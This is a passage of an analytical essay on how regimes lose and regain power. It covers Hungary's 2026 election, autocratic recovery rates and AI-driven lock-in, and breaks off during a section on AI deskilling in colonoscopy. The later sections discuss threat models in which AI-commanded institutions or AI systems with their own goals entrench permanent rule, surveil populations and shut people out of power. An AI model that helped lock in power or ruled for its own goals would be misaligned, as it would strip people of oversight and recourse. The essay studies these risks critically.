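- All adults can vote.
- The government broadly protects freedom of speech, the press and association.
- No unelected body, such as an army or a monarchy, limits what the elected government can do.

They add a fifth test, a reasonably level playing field, because a government can cripple its opponents without clearly failing the other four. For example, it can avoid violating press freedom by arranging for a friendly businessman to buy a newspaper instead of closing it. A competitive authoritarian regime fails on elections, civil liberties or the playing field, and often on all three. Unlike in a full autocracy, the opposition still has a legal route to power.

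Incumbents can have an unfair advantage in money, media and law. In Taiwan, the ruling party owned a business empire worth $4.5 billion and outspent its opponents by more than 50 to 1. In Peru, the intelligence service paid private television stations up to $1.5 million a month to limit their coverage of the opposition. In Venezuela in 2003, the electoral authorities threw out signatures calling for a recall vote on President Hugo Chávez, and he used the delay to rebuild his support and survive the vote.

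Courts and election bodies are especially valuable to control because they settle disputes about everything else. A ruler who has filled them with allies can break the remaining rules and expect to get away with it.

Way and Levitsky (2010) argue in *Why Democracy Needs a Level Playing Field* that unequal access to money, media and the state often harms competition more than fraud or repression does. It also weakens the opposition between elections, when parties short of money shrink, collapse or go over to the government. Foreign critics have little to object to when a government keeps its advantage this way, without fraud or violence.

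### What became of 35 such regimes

Levitsky and Way followed all 35 regimes that were competitive authoritarian at some point between 1990 and 1995. By 2008, fifteen had democratised. In another ten, the incumbent had lost power at least once but the successors also ruled undemocratically. In the remaining ten, the incumbent or a chosen successor was still in charge.

Incumbents lost power in 25 countries, but ten of those countries still didn't become democracies. The new rulers there used the compliant courts and unfair advantages over the opposition that they had inherited.

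Levitsky and Way attribute the different outcomes mainly to two factors. One is linkage, the density of a country's economic, political and social ties to the United States and the European Union (EU). Where linkage was high, as in Eastern Europe and the Americas, the West was more likely to respond to abuses, and more people at home had something to lose from isolation. No authoritarian government in these countries lasted until 2008, and nearly every change of power led to democracy.

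Where linkage was low, the outcome depended mostly on the incumbent's organisational power, which is the reach and cohesion of the state and the ruling party. Well-organised incumbents in Malaysia and Zimbabwe survived serious challenges. Badly organised ones could fall to weak oppositions, particularly if the country was also vulnerable to Western pressure, which Levitsky and Way call leverage. They acknowledge that Benin, Ghana and Ukraine democratised when their theory predicted they wouldn't.

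Levitsky and Way (2020), in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, classified the same 35 countries again as of 2019. Comparing their two lists shows how many had moved:

| Situation in 2008 | Countries | Democracies in 2019 | Not democracies in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had democratised | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Incumbent had fallen, but no democracy | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Incumbent or chosen successor still in power | 10 | 2 | 8 |

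Five of the 20 countries that weren't democracies in 2008 had become democracies by 2019. That is consistent with a constant chance of about 2.6% a year, or an average wait of 39 years, though with so few cases the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6% a year. Over the same period, five of the 15 democracies stopped being democracies, or about 3.6% a year, so neither condition was close to permanent.

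Even with Western pressure fading, only five of the 35 regimes had become closed or almost uncontested autocracies by 2019. Levitsky and Way say this is mainly because people in most countries still see elections as the only legitimate way to gain power, and because many autocrats can't suppress their opponents. In Kyrgyzstan in 2010, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police, took over government buildings and brought down the president. Some of the exits in the table therefore happened because the ruler was weak, and we can learn little from them about how a strong ruler might lose power.

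### How Fidesz tilted the field in Hungary

Hungary is a harder test because its government was well organised. The country had been a stable democracy since 1990 and an EU member since 2004. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution without anyone else's agreement.

It did so in 2011. The new constitution, the Fundamental Law, removed important checks on the prime minister. Fidesz enlarged the Constitutional Court and filled it with loyalists, then did the same to the National Election Commission, which then rejected nearly every election complaint on technical grounds. By 2012, Fidesz loyalists also held the audit office, the public prosecutor's office and the national bank.

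The tilted field made Fidesz harder to beat, and the rules limited what a winner could do afterwards. Only a two-thirds majority could amend the constitution or the cardinal laws, which regulate many of the main institutions. Orbán's appointees would also still be in office after he lost. An opponent with an ordinary majority could form a government but would have to govern under Fidesz's constitution and alongside Fidesz's judges and prosecutors.

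Hungary's Fidesz government took over most of the media without closing newspapers or arresting journalists. In 2014, for instance, a pro-government company used loans from two banks with government ties to buy Origo, a leading news website that had been very critical of the government. State advertising went to friendly outlets, and many private companies stopped advertising in unfriendly ones because they feared the consequences. By late 2018, Fidesz's allies controlled more than 500 outlets.

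Fidesz changed the electoral system too. It redrew constituency boundaries in its own favour and banned campaign advertising on private media, which left television campaigning mostly to the biased state channels. It also abolished runoffs, which give opposition voters a chance to unite behind one candidate. Without a runoff, a governing party with 45% of the vote in a constituency beats two opposition parties with 30% and 25%.

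In 2014, Fidesz's share of the vote fell to 45%, but it kept its two-thirds majority. Strict proportionality would have given it about 90 of the 199 seats, too few even for an ordinary majority.

Hungary's close ties to the West should have led to penalties for all this, but the EU took little action between 2010 and 2018. Fidesz belonged to the largest group in the European Parliament, whose members protected it in return for its votes. Levitsky and Way wrote in January 2020 that Orbán's hold on power "appears secure". Six years later he lost by a landslide, which is a good reason to be cautious about outside judgments of how entrenched a government is.

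### The defeat of April 2026

On 12 April 2026, Hungarians voted for the Tisza Party, which had never run in a national parliamentary election. Its leader, Péter Magyar, had come from Fidesz. The table gives the final results from XpatLoop's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority in Hungary* (2026) and Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026).

| Party | List votes | Share | Constituencies won | List seats | Total seats |
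|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 3,385,890 | 53.18% | 96 | 45 | 141 |
| Fidesz and its ally KDNP | 2,458,337 | 38.61% | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Our Homeland (far right) | 358,372 | 5.63% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Turnout was 79.6%, according to the Hungarian Central Statistical Office's *Parliamentary Elections in Hungary 2026* (2026). It had not exceeded 70.5% in any earlier election since 1990. Sasipornkarn and Janjevic (2026), in *Hungary election*, report that Orbán conceded defeat, calling it "painful".

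A stagnant economy, rapid inflation and the EU's suspension of billions of euros in funding had weakened him. In 2024 it also emerged that a man who had helped cover up sexual abuse in a children's home had received a presidential pardon, which badly damaged a party that claimed to defend families.

But voters had been unhappy before, when they had no challenger they expected to win. D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report for campaigners against authoritarian governments, argues that Fidesz had long benefited from seeming unbeatable. By 2025, more Hungarians expected Tisza to win than expected Fidesz to. People who believe the government can't lose have less reason to vote, give money or risk their jobs by campaigning, much like the townspeople in the earlier example, who will march only if they expect enough others to join them.

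Magyar also found ways around the Orbán-friendly media. He visited more than 700 towns and villages, sometimes holding over five events a day, and Tisza set up more than 2,500 local groups. He filled social media with livestreams and jokes. D-Hub describes Orbán's use of AI in the campaign as a flop, and says Magyar turned some of the government's AI propaganda into his own material.

Several opposition parties made Fidesz easier to defeat by standing aside to avoid splitting the vote. Civil society groups and independent media also helped. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Fidesz Lost* (2026) describes how the groups organised election-day monitoring to deter manipulation, and how the media gave a platform to defectors and whistleblowers.

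These explanations were all offered after the election, and one election can't show which factor mattered most. If Orbán had won, analysts could have explained that by pointing to the media and the electoral map. The frozen EU money fits Levitsky and Way's account of Western pressure, but if linkage to the West did help bring him down, it took 16 years.

### How the winner's bonus changed hands

Hungary elects 106 members of parliament from single-member constituencies and 93 from party lists. Tisza won 91% of the constituencies but only 48% of the list seats, so its advantage came entirely from the constituencies.

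If all 199 seats had gone to the three parties in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have had 109, Fidesz 79 and Our Homeland 11. Tisza could have governed with 109 seats but couldn't have amended the constitution, which takes 133 according to Kyiv Post. Under the actual system, it won 141. Tisza won a seat for about every 24,000 list votes it received, compared with about 47,000 for Fidesz.

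Fidesz expected to be the largest party, so it built an electoral system that rewarded the largest party. That system then gave its opponent, Tisza, the majority needed to dismantle Fidesz's other protections. With just nine fewer seats, Tisza would have governed without that majority, and Orbán's constitution and appointees could have obstructed it for years.

Boundaries drawn to favour one party don't help it much against a landslide. Suppose the challenger's lead varies between constituencies in a bell curve around its national lead, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the boundaries give the incumbent 4 points in every constituency. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for Hungary.

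| Challenger's national lead | Constituencies won on fair boundaries | Constituencies won on tilted boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 53 of 106 | 37 of 106 |
| 5 points | 73 of 106 | 57 of 106 |
| 15 points | 99 of 106 | 92 of 106 |

The tilt deprives the challenger of 16 seats in a tied election but only seven when the challenger leads by 15 points. Tisza led the list vote by 14.6 points. Tilted boundaries can even backfire, because a party that spreads its supporters thinly to win many constituencies narrowly may lose most of them at once.

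Entrenchment of this kind lowers a government's chance of losing a close election, but it helps much less once the government has become very unpopular. A government that has won several close elections in a row may not notice this limit until it is too late.

### What Tisza has and hasn't undone

Orbán's appointees stayed in office when he left. On election night, Magyar called on the president, senior judges, the chief prosecutor and the heads of the audit office and media authority to resign, according to Kun.uz's *Hungary’s Tisza Party wins parliamentary majority in election setback for Orbán*.

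A hundred days after the election, *Breaking the Spell* reported that Hungary had a new president and that Tisza had reshaped the Constitutional Court, the judiciary and some of the cardinal laws, "not always without controversy". The government had set up an agency to recover public assets, begun restructuring public broadcasting, and opened the way to recovering €16.4 billion in frozen EU funds.

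The electoral system still favoured the largest party. The government had promised a new constitution, with citizens taking part in the drafting and a referendum at the end, but expected the drafting alone to take 12 to 18 months.

Tisza now holds the same kind of power that Fidesz used in 2011. The two opposition parties cannot block a constitutional amendment, because that takes 67 votes and they have 58 between them. No left-wing party is in parliament, although progressive voters helped Tisza win. *Breaking the Spell* is sympathetic to the new government but asks how much leeway its supporters should give it.

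If Tisza lets the officials whom Orbán appointed to protect his party serve out their terms, they can go on protecting it, but removing them early would set a precedent for the next two-thirds majority to remove independent officials. *Hungary After Orbán* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, suggests judging the government by whether it builds a system "that no leader can capture again".

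Electoral reform would be the best evidence of that, because a proportional system would have given Tisza 32 fewer seats on the 2026 votes. Only Tisza has enough seats to change the system, but it has the least to gain from doing so, at least while polls put its support at 68%. Its one selfish reason to act is that it could also lose first place, as Fidesz just did after assuming it never would.

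The worry seems reasonable, because in ten of the 35 regimes the old ruler fell and the new one governed much as he had. Hungary's ties to the West make it more like the countries where a change of power nearly always led to democracy. However, those changes happened when the West was doing much more to promote democracy than it does now.

### How often do countries recover?

Hungary is only one case, and people pay more attention to dramatic recoveries than to regimes that stay in power. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts cases systematically, using yearly democracy scores from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg.

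They define autocratisation as a substantial and sustained decline in a country's democratic attributes. A democratic turnaround is such a decline that leads, within five years of its end, to a substantial recovery that is partly a reaction to it. Zambia is one of their examples. Its government restricted free speech and assembly from about 2014 and looked secure by 2021, but lost an election to an opposition that had organised largely out of sight.

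Between 1900 and 2022, 98 democratic declines, or 48%, became turnarounds. Over the last 30 years, the share was 70%. In 93% of turnarounds, the country ended up about as democratic as before the decline began, or more so. Nord (2025) extended the count to 2023 and found that 102 of 198 declines, or 52%, became turnarounds.

A complete breakdown of democracy didn't prevent recovery. Of the 44 turnarounds that began in democracies, 39 passed through a period of autocracy, and almost all of those countries became democracies again.

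These figures are encouraging but easy to misread:

- **They leave out slow recoveries.** Ghana's democratisation from 1992 doesn't count, because it came a decade after the 1981 coup. The other half of declines did not therefore last forever.
- **A turnaround need not end in democracy.** A mild autocracy can become harsher and then return to being a mild autocracy.
- **The recent rate is uncertain.** Many declines are still under way, as V-Dem cautions in a policy brief based on the same data, and some of them may never reverse.
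- **They don't show how long recoveries last.** A country that regains its old score has recovered even if it declines again later.

Among the 35 regimes, a third of those that had democratised by 2008 were no longer democracies in 2019.

The average turnaround came about five years after the decline began. This partly reflects the five-year limit in the definition, but it also fits a chance of exit that starts high and falls as a ruler becomes entrenched. Nord and colleagues' 52% is probably the wrong figure for a regime that has already lasted a decade or more. The 2.6% a year among Levitsky and Way's undemocratic regimes is a better guide, since most of them had lasted that long by 2008.

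Wiebrecht, Sato and colleagues studied eight recent democratic recoveries, including those in Ecuador, South Korea and Zambia, to find what they had in common. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* lists the five elements they identified: constraints on the executive, mass mobilisation, changes of government, an opposition united with civil society, and international support. Hungary had several of these in 2026. But because all eight countries recovered, we can't tell from the study how many others had the same elements and failed to recover.

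### Rulers who didn't let themselves lose

Nicaragua contrasts with Hungary. The left-wing Sandinistas were voted out in 1990, but after their leader, Daniel Ortega, won back the presidency in 2006, they made sure they couldn't be voted out again.

Levitsky and Way describe what followed. In 2008, the authorities took away one opposition party's legal status and replaced the leader of another with an Ortega loyalist. In 2009, a Supreme Court packed with Ortega's allies overturned the constitutional ban on re-election. He won again in 2011, in a vote that credible observers said was impossible to verify. A 2014 reform allowed him to run as often as he liked, and in 2016 the main opposition force lost its seats in the legislature.

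Nicaragua's opposition, shut out of elections, turned to street protests in 2018. The government crushed them, leaving hundreds dead. By the end of 2019, Levitsky and Way considered the country a full-scale dictatorship.

Orbán tilted the election in his own favor but let his main rival run, while Ortega decided who could run. Ortega could also withstand more foreign disapproval. Venezuela gave him cheap oil and an estimated $4.5 billion in aid, and his cooperation with the United States on trade, drugs and border security softened the US response. US aid and trade held steady until at least 2017.

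Cambodia's ruler, Hun Sen, took a similar path. Western pressure had forced him to allow competitive elections in the 1990s. Once that pressure weakened and China began to support him, he banned the main opposition party and jailed or exiled its leaders. Venezuela, where Chávez's allies had delayed the recall vote in 2003, was also a full autocracy by 2019.

Other rulers tried to avoid defeat and failed. In late 2018, after a Russian naval attack, Ukraine's President Petro Poroshenko declared martial law, which would have postponed an election. His party was weak, and partly because his own allies opposed him, he had to let the vote go ahead and lost heavily. In Madagascar in 2002, President Didier Ratsiraka fell after a stolen election because the army refused to put down the protests.

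Ratsiraka's fall depended on defection, as did Poroshenko's retreat to some extent. In Honduras, by contrast, President Juan Orlando Hernández won re-election in a vote with irregularities, and massive protests did not remove him. Business leaders and military officers felt little pressure to abandon him because they didn't expect to lose American support by staying with him.

### Which means of reversal did each ruler lack?

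Compute played no part in these contests, so the comparison covers rules, information and enforcement.

| Ruler | What he controlled | What he lacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbán, Hungary | Constitution, courts, election commission, most media | Control over who could stand, social media and face-to-face campaigning; he never tested enforcement | Lost and conceded |
| Poroshenko, Ukraine | The presidency and emergency powers | Allies willing to postpone the election | Lost the election |
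| Ratsiraka, Madagascar | Enough of the electoral process to steal the result | Enforcement, because the army stood aside | Fell from power |
| Ortega, Nicaragua | Supreme Court, parties' right to compete, security forces | Nothing his opponents could use in 2018 | Stayed in power |

On the whole, this supports the control argument, which predicts that rulers who hold more of the means of reversal lose less often. But four cases chosen for their contrast can only illustrate the argument, and it is easier to spot what a ruler lacked once he has fallen. In 2020, two leading experts on regimes like Orbán's thought his control of the rules and the media was enough to keep him in power.

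The Hungarian case also doesn't show whether voters could remove a ruler who was determined to stay. Orbán's control of the courts, the election commission and most of the media allowed him to win with less support than he would otherwise have needed, but it couldn't make up for a deficit of 927,553 votes. To stay in office after losing, he would have needed officials to falsify the count or police to protect him if he rejected the result. Because he conceded, nobody found out whether they would have done it.

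## Does the record of human regimes carry over to AI?

Every ruler in the historical record was mortal, had foreign rivals and relied on other people to carry out orders. Advanced AI might free a ruler from all three constraints. If it did, past rates of recovery would be a poor guide to the chance of people regaining power.

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case for this. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The dominant side in its argument is an institution whose AI systems reliably pursue the goals its founders chose, so the argument applies best to a human group that commands AI.

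### Why past states were unstable

Foreign armies ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Other countries can also destabilise a state without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

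AI doesn't remove this threat directly. The threat would disappear if one government ran the world, but *AGI and Lock-in* claims only that a large enough part of the world could set up such a government if it wanted to. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, but he suggests ways it could end. A developer that automated research a few months before anyone else might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and leave each other alone, or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack.

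Rulers also die, and their successors often want different things. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Yet an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Both could be right, because most dictators may fall for other reasons before they grow old, while in a regime as secure as the Soviet one, change came mainly when a leader died. If so, ending ageing would most help rulers who had already dealt with every other threat.

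Medical research by AI might stop people ageing, or a ruler could hand over power to AI systems, which don't age. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. This assumes that the copies would cooperate, but *AGI and Lock-in* points out that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. A Politburo made up entirely of such copies therefore doesn't seem very stable.

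New technologies can favour new values. Agriculture led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shifts in values would stop once society had invented everything important. Finnveden and his co-authors think they could stop mattering sooner, because a side with a big enough lead would stay ahead even if a new technology favoured its opponents.

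But before that point, AI would speed up technological and social change, and they expect wars and shifts of power to speed up too. If the events that topple governments came ten times as often, a 2% annual chance of losing power would become about 18%. The first years of advanced AI might therefore be less stable than the historical record suggests, which would give rulers a strong motive to invest in stability early.

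The remaining cause is rebellion. Reliably loyal machines would prevent revolts that succeed because soldiers or other essential supporters join in or stand aside. Only a large gap in power would prevent revolts that succeed even when those supporters stay loyal. Loyal machines would have to run the power stations, factories and administration as well as the army, since people could otherwise bring the institution down by stopping work.

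*AGI and Lock-in* doesn't present these four causes as a complete list, and none of them covers what happened in Hungary, where a ruler lost an election and left office. An ageless ruler with robot soldiers and no foreign enemies could still lose an election and leave office. AI would prevent this only if it changed how elections work or made rulers less willing to accept the result.

### How an AI-run institution could last

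To last, an institution would also need to preserve its goals, keep its staff loyal and stop rivals from growing strong.

Writing preserves only a little of what people wanted, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology. A future institution could store a whole mind, either a copy of a founder's mind or an AI that had studied the founders' aims in detail, and consult it on hard cases.

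Digital error correction would keep the stored mind intact. In the simplest version, the institution stores each piece of data several times and uses the value found in most copies. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases with three copies, once in 100,000 with five, and less than once in two billion with eleven. Storing copies on several continents would protect them against local disasters.

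Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their builders intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem. It would need only human-level AI, and because it could ban competing systems, its own could be slow and expensive. It could test them in simulated crises, often reset them to a state it had already tested, and have fresh copies supervise long-running ones.

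The institution would then mainly have to stop outsiders from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or escaping into space. It might even be able to afford constant surveillance of everyone. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. One AI watcher for each of eight billion people would therefore cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Two decades at the slow rate would cut the annual cost to about $19 trillion, and one decade at the fast rate would cut it to about $2.3 trillion. These rates may not continue, because current hardware is approaching physical limits. But *AGI and Lock-in* also considers surveillance on this scale far more than such an institution would need.

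The paper presents its claims about storing information and defending the institution as solid, and those about loyal AI and stable goals as less certain. The main risk it identifies for defence is cybersecurity, because a hack that does limited damage in a decentralised world might cause problems everywhere in a centralised one.

These claims are about what is feasible. They do not show that anyone is likely to build such an institution, and they assume uncontested dominance and AI that reliably serves whoever holds it. A reader could accept the whole argument and still put the chance of permanent dominance at only 7%, given a 20% chance that one side gains dominance, a 50% chance that it then tries to make that dominance permanent, and a 70% chance that the attempt succeeds.

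The paper also predicts that AI systems with other goals will probably end up ruling if people fail to make AI reliable, but it doesn't examine whether their rule would be stable. Like the control argument, it tells us little about automated institutions that nobody steers.

However, the argument tries to establish far more stability than is needed to shut people out for practical purposes. An institution with a 90% chance of lasting a million years must have an annual risk of falling of about one in 9.5 million. Even if the risk were roughly a thousand times higher, at one in 10,000, the loss of control would be practically irreversible. An objection could therefore refute the million-year claim without giving anyone alive today a realistic hope of regaining control.

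### Securing power in stages

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) called the claims behind this image contentious, including the claim that society is relatively easy to shape now.

In his 2025 restatement, MacAskill describes a constitution that AGI enforces. Its founders would train an AGI to understand and uphold the text, give it enough power to do so, and store copies of the AGI in several places. They would regularly reload the original version to check that its working successors hadn't changed. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

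The founders wouldn't need all this technology at the start, because they could use one secure period to secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, a government uses ten secure years to secure the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure the next forty. If each stage had a 95% chance of success, the government would have a 60% chance of completing ten stages, or 10,230 years. It would still almost certainly fall eventually unless the later stages were safer than the earlier ones.

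As evidence that rulers try to do this, he lists countries whose leaders have recently succeeded in entrenching their power. The list, published in August 2025, includes Hungary, where Orbán lost eight months later, and Russia, China and Belarus, whose leaders remain in power.

### Losing the rules without a coup

When Fidesz rewrote Hungary's constitution, everyone could see who was doing it. If AI took over lawmaking, people could lose control of the rules less visibly. Automated institutions would then dominate, and nobody would need to seize power.

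Kulveit and colleagues write that AI would appeal to governments because they could use it to issue regulations almost instantly and apply them more consistently. AI might then go beyond advising politicians and drafting their bills to deciding routine court cases. This would remove the discretion that human officials use when they apply a rule to a particular person. In the extreme case, laws would be better suited to the AI systems applying them than to the people living under them.

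Parliament would keep its right to amend the law but lose the ability to predict what an amendment would do. Suppose a change to pension law interacts with 200 other provisions, and parliament's lawyers have an independent 99% chance of understanding each interaction correctly. They would have a 13% chance of getting all 200 right.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that the US Congress can't anticipate every choice involved in building AI for government. The paper therefore proposes requiring the executive branch to get Congress's approval before deploying AI in certain high-risk settings. Legislators could then block a deployment while they still had the power to do so. The requirement would help less if control were handed over to AI in many small steps.

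AI could also protect the rules by which people compete for power. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good to let an institution change only through a few accepted means, such as democratic votes. An AI enforcing a constitution of this kind could guarantee elections and refuse to obey a president who had lost one. But the AI would have to recognise a fair vote, and if its designers got this wrong, people might have no way to correct the mistake.

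### Would the institution keep its goals?

Error correction can preserve a file, but a working AI system has to keep learning. Its values may be a mixture of habits and rules of thumb, as people's seem to be, and new experiences could shift them. To guard against this, Finnveden and his co-authors suggest putting the same question to many copies with slightly different backgrounds and following the majority.

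This would work against random drift but not against a weakness that all the copies share. A clever but mistaken argument that persuades one copy may persuade all eleven. An institution could guard against this by no longer investigating new ideas, or even by halting technological progress, but it could do so safely only if it had no serious rivals.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection to MacAskill's book. He argues that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change, and that software doesn't die either but "consistently rots". He thinks MacAskill's prediction requires a single AI system to rapidly outgrow everybody else, which he doubts will happen.

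Hanson's examples show that a long life doesn't guarantee stable values. They are weaker evidence about an institution that could reload its founders' minds, because no firm or nation has been able to do that.

An institution whose goals drifted at random would have no particular reason to give power back to the people who had lost it. They would benefit only if the drift happened to favor them.

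### A new ruler is not a return of human power

Hanson finds a world of competing immortals easy to imagine, and several AI-backed powers might well stop any one of them from becoming permanent. But the exit probability counts only falls that return power to people, so it excludes cases where one AI-backed ruler replaces another, as in a palace coup.

The difference can be very large. Suppose each AI-backed ruler has a 5% chance of falling each year, so that the average reign lasts 20 years. Historians would call this unstable. If one fall in 20 returns power to people, their chance of regaining it is only 0.25% a year, and they wait 400 years on average, through 20 rulers. If 60% of falls returned power to people, roughly the share that led to democracy in Levitsky and Way's record, the average wait would be 33 years.

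The human record is probably more favourable than the record with AI would be, because new rulers needed people. Many came to power through voters, crowds or soldiers who had changed sides, and all needed workers and taxpayers afterwards. A ruler whose machines had defeated another ruler's machines would need people much less.

Rivalry between AI powers could still help, since people might ally with one side against another, as Bales suggests. Kulveit and colleagues note that states had a reason to extend political rights because they needed motivated armies. Competing AI powers might offer people similar rights, but only while people had something useful to give them.

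Competition between AI powers could also be bad for people. Karnofsky suggests it might favour whichever digital beings worked hardest and fought most aggressively for resources, until they populated most of the galaxy.

Rivalry might not last either. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could claim energy and materials elsewhere in the solar system and outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Rivals could also agree to stop competing. MacAskill describes treaties in which two countries build their military and police AI to enforce the agreement, and each can verify that the other has done so. Such a treaty could prevent a war, but it could also protect both governments from their own people.

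### Would rulers choose permanence?

*AGI and Lock-in* concedes that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution they could never change. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued against locking in today's best guesses about a good future, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet. He also thought it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so.

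A dictator might reach the same conclusion and give up power voluntarily. MacAskill accepts this possibility but thinks dictators would be less likely to reflect on their values, since they would never have to hear an opposing view. If they lived longer, they would also give up more years of power by stepping down.

Rulers can keep their own options open without keeping anyone else's open. A dictator could avoid making any policy permanent, so that he could change his mind later, and still make sure nobody could remove him.

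Karnofsky thinks a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to achieve it, so successive governments would also have to keep refraining from trying. If each of 20 successive governments had an independent 10% chance of trying, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did.

MacAskill's book therefore supports institutions that would limit how dominant any country could become and give humanity time to reflect. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to do this could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. MacAskill acknowledges a related "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to avoid locking in much more.

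### If AI spreads slowly

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. According to Aalborg University's summary, they expect its effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions are sufficient to keep it under human control. In a presentation of the argument, Narayanan separates the invention of new methods from their use in products and from the diffusion of those products, which includes the time people take to adapt. He stresses the big gap between models and products.

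*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published a follow-up with the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They respond to a critic who agrees that AI's economic effects so far look normal but thinks its risks justify restricting what companies may release. They would rather make society more resilient, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in this.

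Slow diffusion of AI would help people by keeping rulers dependent on human workers and taxpayers for longer and by giving institutions more time to adapt. It would do less to prevent a ruler from automating the police and the army first, since this doesn't require AI to have spread through the whole economy. It also affects when people might lose power more than whether they could regain it afterwards.

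The table shows how these arguments apply to the conditions that made past regimes reversible. Its judgments are tentative, and those about AI systems with their own goals assume that the systems can run and repair themselves.

| Condition in past regimes | Would it hold if a human group commanded AI? | Would it hold if AI systems ruled for their own goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals could defeat or weaken the regime | Yes, until one power dominates or the rivals reach a lasting settlement | Yes, on the same terms, but the victor might also be an AI system |
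| Rulers aged and died | Yes, unless medicine ends ageing or the ruler hands over to AI | No |
| New technologies and ideas helped challengers | Probably at first, but less once the ruler has a large lead | Unlikely, because the ruling systems would probably develop them first |
| Soldiers and officials could refuse orders | Partly, while the machines still need people | No, though the AI systems might split among themselves |
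| The regime needed workers and taxpayers | Less and less as AI does more of the work | No |
| A ruler could lose an election and leave | Only if the result still decides who commands the machines | Only if the systems' goals include obeying the result |
| People could understand and amend the rules | Only if they can follow the law without relying on the ruler's AI | Only if the systems keep the law readable and accept amendments |
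| New rulers needed popular support | Much less, if machines decided the contest | Probably not |

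## Could people rebuild lost skills and institutions once they depend on AI?

Taking over the data centres or winning an election restores people's power only if they can then run the country. If they rely on AI for that, their recovery may depend on how quickly they can rebuild the skills and institutions they have lost.

To do without AI, people need capacity, which comes in four kinds. A town's water supply shows the difference:

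- **Individual skill** is an engineer's ability to run the treatment plant by hand.
- **A supply of trained people** means apprentices who can replace that engineer, and someone to teach them.
- **Working organisations** include the water company that plans shifts, orders chemicals and knows whom to call when a main bursts.
- **Physical equipment** includes pumps with manual controls, which a plant designed for AI operators might not have.

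A society can lose one of these and keep the rest. An engineer who is out of practice may recover quickly, but a country with no engineers has to train them from scratch. A country with engineers but no water company has to teach strangers to work together. Nearly all the research on AI so far concerns the first two kinds of loss.

### Do experts lose skills they stop using?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced this kind of AI in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. They compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced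 with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other change at the clinics. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. And doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the adenomas they missed may have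 been mostly the less dangerous ones.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

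| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

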